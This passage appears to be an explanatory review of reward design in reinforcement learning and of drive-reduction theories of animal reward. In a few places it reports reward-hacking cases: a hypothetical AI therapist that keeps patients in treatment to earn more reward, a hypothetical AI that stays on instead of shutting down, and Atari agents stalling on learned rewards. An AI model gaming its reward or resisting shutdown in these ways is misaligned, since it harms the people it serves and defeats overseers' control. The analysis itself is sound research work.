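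To give a milestone bonus only once, the designer has to keep track of which milestones the agent has reached. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues had an agent collect numbered flags in order before heading for the goal, and made the list of collected flags part of the state. Their potential function rose with each new flag. The agent could not collect a flag twice, so it gained nothing by walking back and forth over one.

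Without discounting, the difference in potential adds nothing to the long-run average reward, however large the potential is. With γ = 0.99, the discounted difference still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, by the policy-invariance theorem. But the plain difference would trap the agent in this example if the potential of the intermediate state were above about 240, or twelve times the reward for the goal.

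So the information in V\* does no harm in itself. Ng and colleagues recommend a potential close to V\*, because the agent then barely has to look beyond the next step. Adding the discounted difference of V\* to the true reward gives, on average, the action's advantage, which is its action value minus the value of the state. The best action always has an advantage of 0. In the three-state environment, staying at the intermediate state has an advantage of about −2.1 at every step, so an agent rewarded with the advantage would leave at once.

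Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who noted that the exact advantage preserves the optimal policies but found that agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned advantage was approximate. This is a problem because a learned advantage is always approximate.

### How soccer designers have limited the bonus

Several later soccer systems reward intermediate achievements in ways that leave little to gain from repeating them. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) bred a team of programs by repeated selection and recombination.

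Every item in a program's score counted for more than all the lesser items together. Kicking the ball could improve the score by at most about a hundredth of a point, while each goal was worth a full point, so a player that kicked the ball repeatedly would still rank below one that scored a goal. In a longer draft, Andre and Teller explain that repeated kicks could improve a player's kicking score only up to a fixed limit.

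*Kick-motion Training with DQN in AI Soccer Environment* (2022) replaces the bonus with a penalty. The agent loses 0.1 at every step until it touches the ball and nothing afterwards, so this part of the reward gives it a reason to reach the ball quickly but no reason to touch it again. *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* (2023) gives a single reward for each kick, equal to the ball's initial distance from the target minus its distance once it has almost stopped. This equals the sum of the step-by-step reductions in distance over the whole kick.

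Other designers keep a reward at every step but make it small. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), scoring has a weight of 1,000 and speed towards the ball has a weight of 0.05. At a speed of 1, the robot would have to run towards the ball for 20,000 steps to earn as much reward as one goal.

A repeated reward for a means can also be harmless when the agent can keep collecting it while pursuing the goal. The humanoid robot in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) receives a reward of 1 at every step for keeping the ball in its camera's view, and it can keep watching the ball while it walks up and kicks. In the three-state environment, by contrast, the agent has to leave the rewarded state to reach the goal.

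### What the environment has to be like

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment prone to this failure. The first is that it has high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often. The second is that the agent can often visit states that have a high value but a reward well below average.

Removing the first property weakens the result considerably. If the agent always gets from the common state to the intermediate state in one step (ε = 1), a round takes three steps and the misplaced reward has to exceed 10, half the reward for the goal. If the agent could stay in the goal state and earn 20 at every step, no mixture of reward and value would trap it, because the goal state would have both a higher reward and a higher value than the intermediate state.

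Discounting helps a little in the original environment, since the goal is one step away and the long wait comes afterwards. The threshold for x rises from 1.25 to about 1.4 at γ = 0.99 and to about 3 at γ = 0.9. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, the threshold at γ = 0.99 drops to 0.2, or 1% of the goal's reward. With a time limit, an agent that can observe the time remaining may do best by collecting the misplaced reward until the last moment and then reaching the goal.

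Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur in a broad range of more complex environments, but they don't estimate how many have both properties, and their theorem applies only to the three-state example. They also warn that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The first property seems common, since any job that ends when it is done has a goal the agent can reach only once. The second depends more on the details of the environment, because many intermediate states don't last or are hard to return to.

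One of their hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from therapists' choices might give credit for each short abstention. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI therapist could earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. In another case, people want an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward gives credit for steps towards that. The system could then earn more by staying on and repeating those steps.

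The evidence from trained agents comes from a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards to train agents on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top and stayed there, and a video of the run shows that the learned reward was high during the climb. In Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error in which the agent received a learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

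Stopping on the ladder fits their account well, but it is weak evidence for how much conflation it takes to make an agent stop, because an agent that had never learned the way from the ladder to the key might also stop there. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to compare the learned reward for waiting on the ladder with the learned reward for going on, then correct only that difference and see whether the agent moves.

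## Hungry and thirsty animals: whether reward follows the fall in need

Psychologists have had to infer what rewards an animal from what it learns, because they can't look up its reward for every step as the designer of an artificial agent can. The drive-reduction reward comes from a 1943 theory by the American psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed that food, water and relief from pain all reward an animal in the same way, by reducing a drive.

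A textbook chapter, *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, builds the theory from two quantities, habit strength and drive. Habit strength measures how firmly a situation is tied to a response. After N reinforced trials it equals 1 − 10⁻ⁱᴺ, where i is the individual animal's speed of learning. Hull measured i at 0.0305 in one experiment, which puts habit strength at about 0.07 after one trial, 0.50 after ten and 0.75 after twenty. Drive grows with the time since the animal last ate or drank. The tendency to respond is drive multiplied by habit strength.

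In Hull's theory, if the drive is zero, the tendency to respond is zero too, however strong the habit. A sated animal also has no drive left to reduce, so more food can't teach it anything. Habits never weaken, so a rise in drive doesn't undo what a fall taught. An animal stops responding only because a separate inhibition builds up. In that respect the theory is closer to one-sided progress reward than to the plain difference.

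Hull distinguished need, a shortage in the body, from drive, the psychological state that the shortage produces. Eating relieves hunger almost at once, but nutrients take much longer to reach the cells. Hull thought a reward had to follow a response closely to strengthen it, so he identified reward with the fall in drive rather than the fall in need.

Neal Miller, who spent much of the 1950s testing the theory, left undetected needs out of it. Someone breathing carbon monoxide, for example, needs to get away from it but feels no urge to. The encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar* says that, in the strong form of the hypothesis he tested, an event reinforces a response only if it follows the response immediately and either soon reduces the drive behind it or is closely associated with a later reduction. Under the second condition, a taste that an animal has learned to associate with calories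 could also reinforce a response.

### Sweetness without calories

Saccharin tastes sweet, but it has no nutritional value and passes through the body chemically unchanged. In 1950 Sheffield and Roby taught rats a response with saccharin as the reward. They regarded their work as "essentially sham-feeding experiments", a phrase quoted by Valenstein and Weber in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*. The rats consumed the saccharin, but it did not reduce their need for food. Consistent with this, other rats that drank saccharin kept eating as much ordinary food as before.

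*Reinforcing Properties of Nonnutritive Sweeteners in Dry Compound* reports an experiment in which rats ran down a runway for dry pellets of saccharin and kaolin, a clay. After 250 trials, the rats were still running for the pellets and eating them, with no sign of extinction, the fading of a learned response that no longer brings a reward. Because the pellets were dry, this result counts against an objection that a defender of Hull might raise to experiments with saccharin solution, that the rats were working for the water.

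The same result counts against the idea that sweetness is rewarding only because the rats have learned to associate it with sugar. That association should fade if sweetness repeatedly comes without calories. Valenstein and Weber also cite a study of very young rats, which have eaten little besides their mother's milk. Rat milk contains 2.8% lactose, yet these rats preferred a saccharin solution to a lactose solution.

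Hull accepted that saccharin was a problem for his theory and changed it. In his 1952 version, a reward works by easing the sensations that come with a drive, such as the contractions of an empty stomach. Saccharin could do this by putting something in the stomach, as could anything else an animal swallows, such as a clay pellet. But rats prefer saccharin solution to plain water, which fills the stomach just as well.

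Valenstein and Weber questioned whether saccharin has no effect on the body's state. They injected rats with enough insulin to kill about half of untreated animals, and gave them saccharin solution, water or glucose to drink. Over nine tests, with 154 rats in the saccharin and water groups, significantly more rats died in the saccharin group than in the water group. Glucose protected the rats that drank it. So saccharin is probably not inert. This gives Hull little support, because the mechanisms Valenstein and Weber consider would lower blood sugar, which should increase the need for food. They describe any link between these effects and saccharin's value as a reward as speculative.

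Sheffield and his colleagues concluded instead that the act of eating or drinking is itself rewarding. Others thought the reward was the activity that a sweet taste produces in the nervous system. On either view, an animal can be rewarded without any fall in its need.

### Food that never touches the tongue

If reward depends only on the fall in drive, food put straight into an animal's stomach should still be rewarding. Miller and William Kessen compared feeding by mouth with feeding by stomach tube in 1952. According to *Neuroscience*, a page on a website about Miller's work, he showed that food put directly into the stomach reinforced behaviour, so taste was not essential.

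Later experiments made this less certain. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) describes how Holman tried and failed to repeat a 1962 result by Epstein and Teitelbaum, whose rats had pressed a bar for liquid food delivered to the stomach. Epstein and Teitelbaum had refrigerated the food because it spoiled easily, and it reached the stomach through a tube down the nose and throat, so the rats could feel the cold with each delivery.

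Holman's rats pressed for cold food through such a tube. They were much less likely to press if the food was warm or if the tube bypassed the throat. A few still pressed, but they licked and gnawed the bar as though they were eating it, and rats with a retractable bar did not press for food at all. Holman then paired each infusion with a sip of saccharin solution so dilute that the rats would not press for it alone, and they pressed for the two together. He concluded that food in the stomach changes the reward value of whatever the mouth is sensing, and probably does not reward bar pressing directly.

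This criticism was of Epstein and Teitelbaum's method and doesn't show that Miller's experiments had the same flaw. De Araujo and colleagues found that hungry mice licked a dry metal spout to receive fat through a stomach tube. They licked more for a weak mixture than for a rich one, which kept their hourly calories roughly constant. Sclafani points out that Holman would have counted the licking itself as stimulation of the mouth.

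Animals can learn to prefer a flavour that is paired with food in the stomach. In another of Holman's experiments, hungry rats drank one flavour of saccharin solution before an infusion of eggnog and a different flavour before an infusion of water. Later, with no infusions, they chose the flavour paired with eggnog about 65% of the time, though only for the first 20 minutes. In 1988 Sclafani and Nissenbaum obtained a 96% preference in rats with unlimited food by infusing a carbohydrate while the rats drank.

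A defender of Hull could reply that the sessions ran all day, and that even a rat with a full food bowl gets hungry between meals. An experiment with hungry mice is harder to explain away. The mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a form of glucose that their bodies could not use for energy, but not one paired with fructose, which does provide energy. Sclafani attributes the difference largely to SGLT1, a molecule in the gut wall that binds glucose but not fructose. The gut, like the tongue, seems to detect a sign of food and trigger reward before any shortage has been corrected.

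Miller's laboratory also found a part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, where electrical stimulation made rats eat immediately and show all the other signs of hunger. If reward is a fall in drive, the rats should have worked to turn the current off, but they pressed a lever to turn it on. The Society for Neuroscience's *Neal Elgar Miller* says this shows that reinforcement involves more than drive reduction. *Neuroscience* calls the test inconclusive, which seems safer because the same current may have produced both hunger and a separate reward.

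### Water by mouth and water by tube

McFarland's 1969 experiment measured reward and satiation separately. As Keramati and Gutkin describe it, thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key for water by mouth. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key gave one group water by mouth and the other group the same amount through a fistula, a surgical opening that let the water bypass the mouth.

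Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The birds that received water by mouth switched quickly to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed and stopped. The fistula group never took up pecking the yellow key, although these birds were just as thirsty and would have received as much water per peck.

McFarland also varied the share of water that arrived by each route. The birds stopped responding after the same total amount whatever the share, so the route made no difference to satiation. Water through the fistula therefore reduced thirst without rewarding the peck that produced it. Hull's theory cannot account for this, because it treats the fall in drive and the reward as the same event.

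### A reward for what the taste predicts

Keramati and Gutkin keep drive reduction but separate the reduction that the animal expects from the one that its body undergoes. Let H be the level of water or energy in the body, K the amount that a drink or mouthful really adds, and K̂ the amount that its taste predicts. Then

reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

next level in the body = H + K.

The animal can compute this reward as soon as it tastes something, before digestion. The prediction might come from evolution or experience. Suppose a hungry animal is 10 units below its setpoint, its drive equals that gap, and a portion of sugar adds 2 units.

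| | Sugar by mouth | Sugar by stomach tube | Saccharin by mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first portion | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gap after five portions | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward for the sixth portion | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total reward from six portions | 8 | 0 | 12 |

The first column differs from Hull's theory only at the sixth and last portion, which overshoots the setpoint and brings a penalty. The middle column matches McFarland's fistula group, which could satisfy its need but had no reason to peck.

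The simulated birds learn how much water to expect from each key, counting only the water they taste. In the oral group, the estimate for the yellow key starts low and rises with experience, so pecking rises too. The water also reduces the birds' thirst, and near the setpoint another drink would reduce it only slightly more, so pecking falls. Learning therefore produces the rise in McFarland's curve and satiation produces the fall. The estimate for the green key drops to zero in both groups because that key no longer delivers anything. Keramati and Gutkin note that ordinary reinforcement learning models explain only the rise and ordinary models of homeostasis only the fall.

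In another simulation, half of each portion comes by mouth and half by fistula. The birds come to expect 0.5 units from a peck that provides 1. They peck more slowly than birds that receive everything by mouth, but stop at the same total. This agrees with McFarland's satiation results. The simulation also predicts that birds will reach satiety sooner when more of the water comes by mouth.

The model probably looks more accurate than it is because it adds water to the body in the same step as the peck, whereas real water takes time to leave the gut. A bird that judged its thirst only by the water it had absorbed would keep drinking well past its setpoint. Some faster signal must help to stop real birds, and the equations don't include one.

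### When taste misleads

Keramati and Gutkin explain that saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness leads the animal to expect energy that never arrives. They add that maximising reward keeps the body stable only if the predictions are right on average. Otherwise the potentials no longer cancel from one step to the next. With saccharin, the animal receives a reward of 2 for a predicted fall in drive from 10 to 8, but its drive is still 10 when it takes the next portion. It can therefore collect the same reward indefinitely, much as the bicycle agent kept collecting reward by riding in circles.

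If the animal kept comparing its predictions with the results, it would correct the mistake. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the model in which each prediction moves part of the way towards the real effect, by an amount ε(K − K̂). Even with ε as low as 0.02, 250 portions of saccharin would shrink the predicted benefit to less than 1% of its starting value. The rats in the runway should have lost interest in their dry pellets long before the end. Perhaps an inborn prediction barely changes, or the sweetness of other foods keeps renewing it. Or sweetness may provide a reward unrelated to need.

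Keramati and Gutkin use this last idea to explain overeating. They add a bonus, T, for very palatable food, whatever the drive:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K) + T.

Suppose the drive is the square of the gap, each mouthful adds 2 units and the bonus T is 20. At the setpoint, a mouthful raises the drive by 4, so its reward is 16. The next raises the drive by 12, for a reward of 8, and the third raises it by 20, for a reward of 0. The animal therefore stops about 4 units above its setpoint. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, agents with ordinary food settled at the setpoint and agents with palatable food settled above it.

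Testing sated animals would help decide between the two explanations of why saccharin is rewarding. If it is rewarding only because its taste predicts energy, a sated animal should avoid it, since the taste would predict more energy than the animal needs. A bonus that doesn't depend on need could make the animal drink it anyway.

Swithers and Davidson proposed that when an animal often tastes sweetness without calories, it stops treating sweetness as a reliable sign of calories, and sugary food then triggers weaker versions of the bodily responses that help regulate energy. To test this, they gave some rats a sweet taste that came with extra calories and other rats a sweet taste that did not.

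### The taste of salt

Salt is useful for studying reward because its value changes sign. Rodents normally avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly after a drug has made them lose sodium. In the model, this is because the same taste predicts that sodium will rise above the level the body needs in the first case and return toward that level in the second.

In *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022) applied the model to an experiment with sodium-depleted mice. Mice given salt water directly into the stomach before a ten-minute test drank as much salt water as untreated mice, but mice with a salty taste in their mouths throughout the test drank less. In the simulation, the constant taste predicts relief whether the mouse drinks or does nothing, so doing nothing also becomes rewarding and drinking loses its advantage.

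The stomach result is harder to reconcile with McFarland's birds, for which water through the fistula counted fully towards satiation. Uchida and colleagues assumed that the infusion had met half of the mice's need, and their simulated mice still drank about as much as the controls. But if the real mice had absorbed little of the salt by the time of the test, they would still have needed it, which could explain the result without taste.

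Recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical closely tied to reward learning, show the taste signal more directly. On a widely used but still debated account, a brief rise in dopamine signals a reward prediction error, meaning that an outcome was better than the animal expected. Duriez and colleagues review recordings in which a strong salt solution on the tongue produced a dopamine response that depended on the rat's sodium balance. In sodium-depleted rats, the response disappeared when the experimenters applied amiloride to the tongue. Amiloride blocks the channels by which rats taste sodium but does not correct the shortage in the body, so the response must depend on taste as well as need.

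A taste can wrongly signal that a drink will reduce a need, as lithium chloride does in sodium-depleted rats. Lithium activates the nerve fibres that respond to sodium, and depleted rats that have never had it drink it as readily as sodium chloride, although it cannot replace the missing sodium. Potassium chloride doesn't activate those fibres, and the rats largely ignore it when sodium is available. Since the model gives lithium and sodium the same prediction at first, a rat that drinks lithium and gets no benefit should also come to value sodium less.

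Duriez and colleagues tuned their simulated rats to match the real animals' low preference for potassium, then compared the simulated prediction errors with the dopamine recordings. Both the errors and the dopamine responses were larger after deprivation and smaller near satiety. This is a fair test because they did not use the recordings for tuning, but any model in which reward grows with need would predict changes in the same direction.

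Their reward also leaves out the small amount of sodium the simulated rat loses after every trial, so it is a form of one-sided progress reward. The omission is harmless here because the rat cannot make itself lose sodium faster. The model by Uchida and colleagues includes the loss, so a simulated mouse that does nothing while short of salt receives a small penalty.

### Early signals, late signals and the sated state

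Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately, before digestion can have reduced any need. Keramati and Gutkin describe how hormones can carry information about the body's reserves to these neurons. Ghrelin, which rises with hunger, excites them, while leptin and insulin, which reflect stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. The state of the body can therefore change how strongly they respond to a taste.

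Animals must also receive some later signal, or they could not learn which flavours bring nutrients. In Duriez and colleagues' model, this signal is the difference between the amount the body gained and the amount the taste predicted. For sugar, Sclafani points to the glucose sensor in the gut wall and to sensing in the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver. Sugar in that vein has already been absorbed. The dopamine response to salt on the tongue comes too early to reveal such a signal. To look for one, an experimenter would have to put salt or water into a depleted animal's stomach and keep recording while the body absorbed it.

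Finding out whether the sated state is itself rewarding is even harder. A dopamine signal that encodes prediction error would not respond to a steady, familiar reward, because the animal already expects it. Dopamine would therefore not stay high while the animal remained satisfied, even if being satisfied were rewarding.

The difficulty is a general one. Let V_S(s) be the value of a state under state reward, and V_P(s) its value under plain difference, for the same policy. The identity between the two returns gives V_P(s) = −Φ(s) + (1 − γ)V_S(s). The prediction error under plain difference is

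Φ(s') − Φ(s) + γV_P(s') − V_P(s).

Substituting for V_P cancels the Φ(s) terms and leaves

(1 − γ)[Φ(s') + γV_S(s') − V_S(s)].

The part in square brackets is the prediction error under state reward. Therefore, once an animal has learned the values, the two designs produce prediction errors that follow the same pattern but differ in size.

Suppose an animal with γ = 0.99 expects to stay 10 units below its setpoint forever, but a drink brings it to the setpoint for good. Under state reward, the value rises from −1,000 to 0, so the prediction error is 1,000. Under plain difference, the error is 10. Both designs give zero error before and after the drink. Because a dopamine recording has no natural scale, an experimenter can't tell from it whether a peak represents 10 or 1,000.

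An animal that has not yet learned the values would be more informative. If all the values start at zero, a first drink that reduces the gap from 10 to 8 gives a prediction error of 2 under plain difference and −8 under state reward, because the animal is still thirsty. Duriez and colleagues note that even the first infusion of salt produces a dopamine response. This favours a reward for progress, unless the rats were born with values that fall as the need for salt grows, in which case state reward would also produce the response.

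## Simulated animals rewarded for reducing drive

When recordings leave it unclear what an animal is rewarded for, a modeller can choose the reward for a simulated animal and check whether it behaves like a real one. Keramati and Gutkin chose drive reduction in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and added simulations in their 2014 paper.

### One drive for many needs

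The state of the body, H, lists the level of every regulated variable (h₁, h₂ and so on), and each variable has its own setpoint (h₁\*, h₂\* and so on). The drive combines all the gaps into one number:

D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

An outcome that changes the body by K earns a reward of D(H) − D(H + K).

With n = m = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the setpoint. In their 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin instead use n > m > 1. If n = 4, m = 2 and water is the only unmet need, the drive is the square of the gap between the water level and its setpoint, and a drink of 2 units earns the following.

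| Water before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units short | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 2 units short | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 unit short | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the setpoint | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 units over | 4 | 16 | −12 |

Some older models multiply the size of an outcome by the animal's deprivation, so a drink at the setpoint earns nothing, and for a thirsty animal a drink twice as large always earns twice as much. Under drive reduction, an animal 10 units short earns 100 from a drink of 10 and 0 from a drink of 20, and anything larger brings a penalty. Keramati and Gutkin propose using this rise and fall in reward as drinks get larger to test their model against the older ones.

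### Four patterns in behaviour

Larger doses earn more reward, up to the setpoint. For an animal 10 units short, 1 unit earns 19, 2 units earn 36 and 4 units earn 64. The same dose also earns more when the animal is more deprived, as the table shows. Both patterns match experiments in which rats must do more work for each reward than for the last. The rats keep going longer for larger rewards and when they are hungrier.

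A deficit in one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. A drink of 2 units gives a reward of 36 to an animal that is 10 units short of water and fully fed. If the animal is also 10 units short of food, the reward falls to about 23, and at 20 units short of food it falls to about 7. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which calcium deprivation reduced the appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibited sexual behaviour.

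This kind of competition requires the animal to know which need each action serves, but habits apparently don't store that information. The 2011 paper suggests that when an animal's drive changes, its habit system multiplies all its stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old. Extra thirst would then strengthen a rat's habit of seeking food, whereas competition would weaken it. Keramati and Gutkin show that this rescaling is accurate only when all the gaps grow in the same proportion.

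The fourth pattern is risk aversion. For an agent that is 10 units short, a certain drink of 2 units earns a reward of 36, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing earns 32 on average. In a simulation, an agent learned to prefer a compartment that supplied energy steadily over one that supplied the same average amount erratically.

These patterns depend on the exponents. When only one need is unmet, deprivation and risk matter only if n is larger than m. With the straight-line drive, every drink of 2 units earns 2 until the animal reaches its setpoint. Competition requires m to be above 1, because with m = 1 the needs simply add up. (The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2, which is the wrong way round. With n = 3 and m = 4, a drink of 2 units would earn 0.87 for an animal 10 units short and 1.68 for one 2 units short.)

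So the patterns are evidence about the shape of the drive, which Keramati and Gutkin chose to fit them, but not that animals receive reward for progress. An animal rewarded for its state would compare −D(H + K) for drinking with −D(H) for doing nothing, and the difference is again D(H) − D(H + K). For a single choice, the two designs predict the same preference with the same strength.

### The hill walk

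When the discount factor γ is below 1, maximising discounted drive reduction also minimises discounted drive. This is the central result of both papers. The 2014 proof uses the return identity and applies to paths that end at the setpoint.

Keramati and Gutkin explain the role of discounting with an hour's walk through hills, from a drop-off point to a pickup point. Height stands for drive, so each metre of descent gives a reward of 1 and each metre of climbing gives a reward of −1. Suppose both points are at 100 metres and the hour is divided into four steps. One walker goes down to a valley at 0 metres, stays there for two steps and climbs back. Another climbs to a ridge at 200 metres, stays there for two steps and comes down.

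With γ = 0.9, the valley walker earns 100 at once and later loses 72.9, for a total of 27.1. The ridge walker loses 100 and later earns 72.9, for a total of −27.1. Without discounting, both totals are 0, so the walker has no reason to prefer the valley.

Without discounting, the descents and climbs cancel, but the heights after each step still add up to 100 metres for the valley and 700 for the ridge. The paper is therefore slightly wrong to describe the summed height as depending only on the two end points. The difference matters because Keramati and Gutkin's conclusion, that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, follows only if the reward is for progress. If animals were rewarded for the state they are in, they would choose the valley without any discounting, at least over a lifetime of fixed length.

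They also say that any form of discounting will do, including hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away might count for 1/(1 + t). An agent that discounts this way tries to keep its drive low, but it weights future drives differently from future rewards. The weight on each drive is the difference between two successive reward weights: 1/2, then 1/6, then 1/12. These fall faster than the reward weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the agent puts more weight on low drive in the near future than its discounting of rewards would suggest. The two sets of weights are proportional only under exponential discounting, where each step multiplies the weight by the same γ.

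### Shivering before the cold

Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals upset their own balance in advance. For example, rats shiver at a signal that predicts cold, which raises their temperature above normal before the cold arrives. The 2011 paper shows how a drive-reduction reward can favour this behaviour.

Suppose the cold will lower the animal's temperature by 4 degrees one step after the signal, and a step later the temperature will return to normal. By shivering at the signal, the animal can first raise its temperature by k degrees. If the drive is the squared gap, the three rewards are −k², then γ[k² − (4 − k)²], then γ²(4 − k)². They add up to

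−(1 − γ)[k² + γ(4 − k)²].

At γ = 0.9, the best choice is to warm up by about k = 1.9 degrees, which gives a return of −0.76, compared with −1.44 for an animal that waits for the cold. As γ approaches 1, the best k approaches 2, half the expected drop, but the factor 1 − γ shrinks the advantage to zero. Anticipation also requires a drive that grows faster than the gap. If the drive is the gap itself, the best choice is not to shiver at all. State reward gives the same total without the factor 1 − γ, so it would make an animal shiver in advance even at γ = 1.

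In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment from 1980, in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive signal before a daily injection of ethanol. Ethanol cools the body, and on the first day the rats' temperature dropped markedly. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. After four sessions without ethanol, the rats had lost some of their tolerance.

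After the signal, the simulated agents could start a warming response or do nothing, and the ethanol followed an hour later either way. The value of each choice was the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Averaged over 500 agents, the warming response became more common and the drop in temperature shrank. When the ethanol stopped, the agents overheated, as the rats had. Without discounting, both choices would total zero if body temperature returned to normal within the 24 hours, so the agents needed discounting to learn the response.

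The simulation had the warming response built in, so it can't explain how rats come to have one. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals will learn deliberate preparations, such as pressing a lever for warmth at a signal of cold. This bolder prediction would be worth testing. Under a rival theory, predictive homeostasis, such preparations are reflexes.

### Avoiding states that nobody survives

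An animal can't learn from experience that a body temperature above 45 °C is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin wanted to know whether a learner could avoid such states without visiting them. They simulated an agent with one internal variable, which had a setpoint of 0. On each trial, the agent moved the variable up or down by one unit. All its action values started at zero, so on its first choice in any state it was equally likely to move the variable up or down.

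One agent started 30 units from the setpoint and never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that started at 30 and ran for 1,500 trials each, the average settled at the setpoint, and the largest deviation was 61. If they had all kept choosing at random, the furthest would have ended up about 200 units from the setpoint.

To go straight from 30 to 40, an agent must choose the outward step ten times in a row, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Most agents turn back sooner. When they return to a state they have already visited, they have a record of the penalty for moving outward and are less likely to do it again. This mechanism protects the agents only because their steps are small and reversible. It would not help an animal that could kill itself with one mouthful of poison. The limit is not absolute either, since about a hundred agents in a population of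 100,000 would reach 40 in their first ten steps.

The agents also avoided extreme states when γ was 0 and when it was 1. The result for γ = 1 seems to conflict with the hill walk, where an agent that doesn't discount has no reason to prefer the valley.

The two results can both be right, because the hill walk concerns the best policy and the simulation concerns an agent that is still learning. At γ = 1, the drive-reduction reward is identical to the discounted difference reward, with no task reward added. Wiewiora's equivalence then applies to any agent that keeps its action values in a table. Such an agent learns as though it received no reward but had started with −D(s) as its estimate for every action in state s, and these initial estimates steer it towards the setpoint. With enough experience the preference should fade, because an outward step loses no reward overall if the agent later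 returns. The run at γ = 1 therefore shows that the influence of good initial estimates can last a long time, and does not contradict the proof that discounting is needed.

The result at γ = 0 is easier to explain. An agent that considers only the next reward will still find the setpoint, because every step towards it reduces the drive. Shivering would test discounting better, because its first step brings a penalty. An agent would never shiver in advance at γ = 0 and would have no lasting reason to at γ = 1.

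Metoyer (2026), *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found in a simulated maze that learning can also go wrong when the best policy is sound. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, it received a drive-reduction reward for three artificial needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The drive started each episode at 0.75. For any γ up to 1, no policy can earn more than this from drive reduction, because after the first relief the drive has to rise before the agent can reduce it again.

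Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. In a sample of 200 mazes, the best policy used this action once or twice and still solved the maze. Yet the trained agents learned to solve it in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset action. They were still choosing actions almost at random, which looks more like a failure to learn than a learned preference for resetting. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, every run succeeded. The limit that drive reduction automatically places on total reward therefore did not prevent the reset action from disrupting learning.

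### Where setpoints come from

Keramati and Gutkin want to avoid the circular claim that animals seek reward, where reward is defined as whatever animals seek. They argue that an experimenter can observe bodily stability. In a 2018 preprint on energy balance, Hulme objected that reinforcement learning and control theory accounts of homeostasis rely on circular definitions, on drive functions without a principled basis, or on the assumption that the environment isn't volatile.

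Keramati and Gutkin offer a partial answer in their 2014 paper. They propose that evolution has determined how often a species occupies each bodily state, and that the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive. A state with a drive of 2 would then be about one-seventh as probable as the setpoint. In principle, a researcher could use this relationship to work out the drive from measurements of healthy animals, without looking at their choices, but the paper does not test it.

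A more direct answer is based on survival. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, describe homeostasis as keeping internal states within bounds compatible with survival. Yoshida and colleagues credit them with the argument that the drive function is compatible with ecological survival curves. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) likewise treats the regulated variables as fundamental to an agent's viability, so that a designer can't choose them at will. This makes the setpoint less arbitrary, but safe bounds don't determine a single best value. If an animal is equally safe anywhere in a range, a drive that rises on either side of one point rewards it for corrections it doesn't need.

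Behaviour alone may not reveal the setpoint. When the drive is the squared gap, Keramati and Gutkin show that their bonus for palatable food, T, has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the number of units in each mouthful. With T = 20 and mouthfuls of 2 units, the animal behaves as if its setpoint were 5 units higher. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the food, because a true setpoint would stay the same, while the apparent shift caused by the bonus would be smaller for richer mouthfuls.

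Some biologists doubt that setpoints exist and think body weight stays steady only because opposing processes happen to balance at that weight. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can describe such a balance with an energy function, whose lowest point then serves as the setpoint. The mathematics still works under this reply, but the claim to have avoided circular reasoning is weaker. If the setpoint is defined as wherever the body settles, the body will stay near it by definition.

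### Deprivation, risk and danger on one side

Animals sometimes make their condition worse for reasons other than anticipation. Yoshida and colleagues add the example of fever, in which a body raises one error to reduce another. Suppose an infection would hold an immune variable 5 units from its setpoint for ten steps. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive over those steps adds up to 250. If a fever also moves temperature 5 units from its setpoint but ends the infection in three steps, the total is about 106. With a γ near 1, an agent that minimises its drive over time will accept the fever.

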